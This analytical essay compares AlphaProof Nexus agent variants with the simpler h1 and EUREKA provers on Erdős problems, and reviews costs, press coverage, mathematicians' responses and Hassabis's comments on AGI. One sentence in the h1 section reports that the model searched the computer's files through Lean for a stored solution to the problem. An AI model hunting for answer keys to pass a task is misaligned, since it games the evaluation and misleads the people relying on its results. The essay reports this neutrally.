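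The paper concludes that the full-featured agent keeps an advantage on the hardest problems, but that depends on which problems count as hardest. The two lowest success rates were on problem 125, where D did better than A, and problem 152, where D did much worse. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If A and D were equally good on problem 125, a gap as large as 10% against 50% would still appear by chance about 14% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The same test gives about 0.5% for the gap in A's favour on problem 152. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence that A is better on 152 than that D is better on 125. On problem 138, both agents always succeeded, and D's only advantage was in cost and time.

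### AlphaProof, the shared database and the language model

The shared database did not help by itself. Agent C never had a higher success rate than A on any of the nine statements, and on five where A had a 100% success rate, C's was at least 10 percentage points lower. AlphaProof by itself made little difference to success rates, since B matched A on every statement except problem 125, but it made B cheaper than A on problems 125 and 12(ii).

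The case for the full-featured agent therefore depends on combining AlphaProof with the database. Adding AlphaProof to an agent that already had the database raised the success rate from 0% to 50% on problem 125 and from 50% to 100% on problem 138. The goal cache may explain this, because it lets the provers share AlphaProof's results. Sharing would help most with a proof that splits into separate lemmas, as the proof for 125 does. But this is a guess, since Tsoukalas and colleagues did not test the agent without the cache.

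Agent D was cheaper with three or six provers than with ten on the easier problems, but no better on the hardest ones.

Changing the language model mattered far more than any of this. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent A with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and agent B with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each combination had 100 provers and 24 hours per problem, and none solved any problem, not even 741(ii), which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved for $23 or less on average.

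AlphaProof alone also solved none of the nine. It had about 64 chip-hours per problem, more than twice what it used as part of the larger agent. But it ran only in its quick search mode, so the test doesn't show what AlphaProof could do at full strength.

When the team planned the large run, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems, which helps explain why they built such an elaborate agent. They then found that a simple agent could do most of the same work. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this improvement to better language models and the compiler's feedback, and they expect the full-featured agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

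### A test set made of agent D's successes

The comparison uses the nine statements because agent D had proved them. Nobody ran agent A on the other 344, so the comparison can show that A can repeat D's successes, but not what else A would have proved.

Suppose the original 353 had included ten statements like Problem 152, each with a 10% chance of success for D and an 80% chance for ten runs of A. D would probably have proved about one of them, and A about eight. Only the one D proved would have entered the comparison, so the later test would have shown that both agents could solve it and missed the other seven. The comparison is much less likely to miss statements that suit D, because those are likely to enter the set.

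The experiment therefore probably understates how well A does relative to D, though it's unknown whether by one statement or several. A fair comparison would run both agents, with the same budget, on all 353 statements or on a random sample of them.

The sequence conjectures come closer to such a test, because Adamczewski ran simple agents on all 492, but those agents used newer models.

### h1: one long attempt with the same model

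Moalla and colleagues kept the model fixed. Their agent, h1, runs a single prover in a loop like agent A's. Whenever SafeVerify rejects the file, a separate call to a language model summarizes the work so far, and the loop continues from the same file until the budget is spent.

The agent h1 used the same Gemini 3.1 Pro and attempted the six of the nine statements whose costs appear in the main text of the AlphaProof Nexus paper. The statements came from Google DeepMind's public files, with the proofs removed and the answers to yes-or-no questions hidden. The agent had no internet access and made sixteen attempts at each statement.

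| Agent | Success rate without problem 125 | Mean cost of a success without problem 125 | Success rate on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| Agent A, group of three runs | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |
| Agent D, one attempt | 76% | $317 | 71.7% |

On the five statements without problem 125, h1 succeeded more often than agent D at well under half the cost, even before counting D's use of AlphaProof. Moalla and colleagues also published the cost of h1's failed attempts. Including those, h1 cost an average of $138 per attempt, or about $167 per proof. There is no such figure for AlphaProof Nexus.

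The main exception is problem 125. All sixteen of h1's attempts ended because Lean took too long to check the file and h1 could not recover. Moalla and colleagues count these as failures and attribute them to the connection to Lean. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model had found the right idea, though agent D finished this proof in half of its attempts.

Leaving out problem 125 also affects the comparison, because D had its clearest advantage over A on that problem. The comparison still includes problem 152, on which D did worst. With both problems left out, D's average would be 92.5%. On all six statements, a single attempt by D succeeded slightly more often than a single attempt by h1. Like the original comparison, the six-statement one uses only statements that D had already proved.

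Another test uses the 100 solved statements from Formal Conjectures. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus had proved 66 of them with a limit of $100 each. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 proved the same number with a $25 limit and 73 with a $150 limit. Moalla and colleagues had to infer which model the Google DeepMind agent used, so they may not have matched it exactly. Still, this is better evidence for simple loops than the Erdős comparison, because nobody chose the problems based on what one of the agents could solve.

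### Tools and prompts in a simple loop

Unlike agent A, h1 has tools for searching Mathlib and for testing fragments of Lean without changing the main file. Moalla and colleagues measured the effect of these tools on 100 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, h1 solved 69 problems with the tools and 49 without them. Some of h1's advantage over agent A on the Erdős statements may therefore come from these tools rather than from making one attempt longer.

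The prompts mattered even more on the Erdős statements. One attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, at the same limit of $150 per attempt. The detailed instructions include the story of George Dantzig, taken from agent A's prompt, and tell the model not to stop just because a problem is open. The model that writes the summaries is told to leave out any claim that a problem is impossible, since the prover would treat it as fact. Moalla and colleagues compared prompts on the same six statements they used to compare their agent with AlphaProof Nexus, so the design could be slightly tuned to those statements.

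During these runs, the model sometimes used Lean to search the computer's files for a stored solution, but there wasn't one. The researchers added a warning that such searches were a waste of effort.

They also ran h1 with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 statements listed as open, and it settled eight. For one of these, it proved that W(k)/2ᵏ tends to infinity, where W(k) is the van der Waerden number from problem 138. Agent D's inequality was too weak to show this. The $500 question about the kth root of W(k) is stronger.

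### EUREKA and the cost of failure

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. EUREKA is a public service for completing Lean proofs that runs on research computers in Texas. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a million output tokens cost $0.60, one twentieth of the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

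The agent works in a loop with Lean and can start up to eight helpers. If a run ends without a proof, a new run starts from the saved file. On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems, EUREKA proved 86% on the first attempt and 670 in the end. The average cost was $0.17 per problem, including all failed attempts.

Putnam problems are hard, but they were written so that a student can solve them within a few hours. Ganguly and colleagues did not try the Erdős statements, so their result does not show that an open-weight model could have proved them. The closest evidence comes from Moalla and colleagues, who ran an earlier DeepSeek model in h1 on the 100 solved statements from Formal Conjectures. It proved 64, almost as many as the development version of AlphaProof Nexus, at $4.89 per problem.

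EUREKA's cost records also help in judging the cost of the Erdős search, because they separate successes from failures. The full evaluation covered 2,012 tasks from eight collections and cost $307. The 116 tasks that EUREKA never solved accounted for 27% of that. Each unsolved task cost about $0.72, six times the $0.12 for each solved one.

If the same ratio held for AlphaProof Nexus, so that a success cost $300 and a failure $1,800, each of the nine Erdős proofs would have cost about $69,000. The ratio may not apply, because the two systems had different limits on how long they could keep trying. But it suggests that the earlier figure of $11,800 is more likely too low than too high.

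## How mathematicians, Demis Hassabis and the press responded

Several accounts of AlphaProof Nexus repeated the price of a few hundred dollars without explaining what it covered. The estimate includes only the Gemini calls in successful runs, so it leaves out the 344 statements on which the agent failed. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* gives it as the cost per problem in both the full headline and the text. Aarhus University gives it as the typical cost for both Erdős problems and sequence conjectures, although proofs of the conjectures averaged only about $10. A reader of either article could wrongly conclude that Google DeepMind can choose an open problem and get a proof for $300.

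*DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), a post on a small website, makes a more serious mistake about Lean. It correctly explains that incorrect proofs fail to compile, but concludes that this removes "the need for human peer review". A reviewer still has to decide whether the Lean statement matches the intended problem and whether the answer is new. People had to correct the wording of problem 741(i), and Vojtěch Rödl had to point out the earlier theorem that answers problem 846. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe formal verification only as a way to choose which proofs people should review.

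Some errors in the press coverage came from the paper. The Decoder and Zhang both report that the basic agent proved the same nine statements but needed more resources for the harder ones. It did need more for problem 125, but it did much better on problem 152. The paper is also the source of the "15-year-old question" about Hilbert functions, which Zanello first asked explicitly in 2022. Most accounts mention nine Erdős problems, but the agent proved nine statements from seven problems.

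Writers also introduced mistakes of their own. The introduction to the assessments by Schmitt and colleagues lists AlphaEvolve as a component of the system, but the full-featured agent only borrows AlphaEvolve's method. ThakiCloud's *AGI Is Still Far Off* ranks Erdős problems among the world's most difficult mathematical puzzles, though only some of them are that difficult.

### Assessments by mathematicians

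Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich gave a fairly cool assessment when the paper came out in *Science*. Schmitt, who does not work in the fields of the proofs, described an impression of how other mathematicians had reacted. Some solutions were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer. Others were partial answers, or ran parallel to existing work that nobody had recognized as a route to a proof.

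Schmitt praised the team for publishing readable proofs as well as Lean files. He is connected to the project through Gergely Bérczi, who co-wrote the paper and helped develop the AI system ProofCouncil as part of a project that Schmitt leads.

Thomas Bloom's response was mostly mathematical, and consisted of his correction to problem 741(i) and his generalization of the result on problem 138.

On 8 October, *Science* printed a commentary alongside the paper. According to Zhang, its message was that the era of AI in research-level mathematics had arrived. This was hard to dispute by then, because OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs two days earlier, but it would have been a bold conclusion to draw from the May preprint alone. Zhang also reports that some mathematicians worry that heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs.

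The Decoder compared the result with an earlier warning from Terence Tao, who had estimated that AI succeeds on 1% to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The agent's success rate of 2.5% is slightly above that range.

### Were the problems hard or neglected?

The best evidence that some of the problems were hard is that specialists had published on problem 12 and on pure O-sequences without settling the questions that the agent answered. Erdős's own guesses about problems 12(ii) and 125 were also wrong.

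The argument that the problems had been neglected rests on the proofs, which are mostly short and use familiar tools. Nature makes a similar point about AI proofs in general. It singles out problem 1196, which Liam Price solved with ChatGPT, because the strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in other AI solutions.

These two cases are compatible, because people can work hard on a problem and still neglect the approach that solves it, as seems to have happened with problem 12. An agent that persistently tries many approaches is useful for such problems, even if it produces no deep new ideas.

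What other people do with a proof probably shows its importance better than how long the problem was open. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems, and within weeks mathematicians substantially improved the result itself.

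The nine Erdős proofs led to less follow-up work than the agent's theorems in optimization and quantum optics, which other people soon extended or strengthened. Both theorems answered questions from researchers who were already working on the subject, so there were people ready to use the results.

### Does a checked proof give understanding?

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." David Bessis left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company. He considers one theorem in an old preprint his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier. If the achievement was finding the right preliminaries, a prover given the finished statement would have skipped the most valuable part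 of the work.

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved a problem at the first attempt after Tim Gowers had spent considerable time on it. Gowers was glad to have the solutions but found the experience unpleasant. He mainly fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts. The literature could then grow enormously within a decade or two, with no community left that truly understands it.

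Tao expects mathematics to go from having too few proofs to having too many. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he argued that people will still have to check results, explain them, decide which ones matter and work them into textbooks and larger theories. Schmitt reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have already roughly doubled in two years, partly because of AI, and that the server now limits each person to two submissions a month.

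Writing a proof in Lean does not prevent people from understanding it. Bloom could generalize the agent's argument for problem 138 because he understood it, and he could concentrate on the idea because Lean had already checked the steps.

But some of the agent's proofs explain very little. For example, its proof of Cloitre's formula for subsets with a whole-number average doesn't indicate where the coefficients come from. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so a mathematician who wants an explanation has to ask for one separately.

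Long formal proofs are harder to learn from. The agent's Erdős proofs were short enough for people to rewrite in ordinary prose, but Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, has 17 million lines. Nobody will learn why the hypothesis is true by reading that proof line by line.

### Searching in Lean or writing prose first

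The case for searching in Lean, as AlphaProof Nexus does, is that the compiler catches errors early and no expert has to read failed attempts. The Decoder considers this approach more systematic and scalable than OpenAI's use of prose.

Writing a proof in prose lets a model cite any theorem in the literature and leave routine details for later. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 281 this way, and Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of a language model solving an open problem. The Decoder finds such results more impressive in some ways, because the model has to work out the whole argument without a compiler's help. But a mathematician who needs a reliable proof may not care how much help the model had.

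The start-up Axiom Math combines the two approaches, according to the Axios newsletter issue *Demis Hassabis pushes AGI urgency* (2026). Its program translates a problem into Lean and proves it there, then mathematicians write a conventional paper around the result. Five journals have accepted papers of this kind. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, argues for publishing the readable proof and the Lean proof together.

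"Autoformalization", the automatic translation of proofs into Lean, has improved quickly. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered how it is changing the field. As it improves, the case for searching in Lean weakens, because a model can look for the idea in prose and still have Lean check the final proof. Searching in Lean would still catch false lemmas early. The AlphaProof Nexus experiments don't show how much that helps, because all four versions of the agent wrote Lean and none worked in prose with the same model and budget.

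### Hassabis on Erdős problems and AGI

In a widely repeated remark, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that today's systems are "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve". Valerio Capraro posted the quotation on X on 25 May 2026, four days after the AlphaProof Nexus preprint appeared. Marcus (2026) used it to argue against the technology journalist Kevin Roose in *This creates problems for the @Kevinroose narrative that AGI is near*.

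Hassabis was probably talking about Erdős problems in general when he said "nowhere near", although the timing makes it look like a comment on the nine proofs. ThakiCloud traces the words to a *Fortune* article of 23 January, four months before the preprint.

Hassabis reasons that answering a question is easier than finding the right one to ask. In an interview with the newsletter Big Technology, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Such a system would have to come up with a "breakthrough conjecture", which he considers much harder than solving one.

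Hassabis describes two tests in *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* (2026), the transcript of an interview that probably took place in 2025. The first is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it can invent special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. The second is to see whether a system can invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than just find a new move, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo did in 2016 when it changed how people play the game.

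AlphaProof Nexus passes neither test. People supplied every Erdős question, and the agent's most inventive steps, such as the blocks in problem 12, were new ideas within existing mathematics. Producing conjectures alone would not be enough either, since the program Graffiti was doing that in the 1990s.

Marcus's use of the remark is less convincing, because Hassabis thinks AGI is only a few years away. During the week of Google's developer conference in May, he told a Stanford audience that he expected it around 2030, give or take a year (transcript by McDowell, 2026). He had closed the conference by saying that people would look back on this time as the "foothills of the singularity". The quotation Capraro posted ends with "I think it's far", which fits these statements only if Hassabis meant that today's systems still lack a lot, not that better ones will take a long time to build.

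The strongest reply comes from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who argued publicly with Hassabis in 2025 over Bubeck's misleading post about GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck says that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so other sciences should see similar progress. He also measures progress by how long a model can imitate a person's thinking, which he says has grown from minutes two years earlier to days or even a week. On this view, the number of solved problems matters less than what the solutions show about the models' general abilities.

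The AlphaProof Nexus results give some support to Bubeck's view, because the general-purpose Gemini did far better without AlphaProof than the specialized AlphaProof did without Gemini. But mathematics has an unusually fast and reliable way to check answers. A new drug or a theory of dark matter proposed by a model can't be checked within minutes, so progress in those fields could be much slower.

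A different objection is that sceptics keep raising the standard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who dismiss each achievement as soon as AI reaches it and then name another that would impress them. Aaronson was not writing about Hassabis, who described the Einstein test before these results, so the charge would not fit Hassabis well. One could also object that hardly any human would pass the test. Hassabis answers that the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so the standard should be what the best brains have done.

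### The view from December 2026

By December, much larger results had overshadowed the nine proofs. In August, The Decoder still described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, as out of AI's reach. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among AI results from a ten-day period, along with several combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old solved with her own AI system on a laptop. Schmitt had concluded in October that AlphaProof Nexus was an interesting data point in May but far less relevant than what OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. By then, people were also arguing about whether companies should compete to solve such problems at all. On 11 September,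 25 Fields medallists declared that the push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark was damaging mathematics and its community, as Tao announced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration criticizes AI companies in general, and the run on 353 Erdős statements was an early and fairly small example of what it objects to. Schmitt disagrees with the protests and regards open questions as common property that mathematicians should not reserve for themselves.
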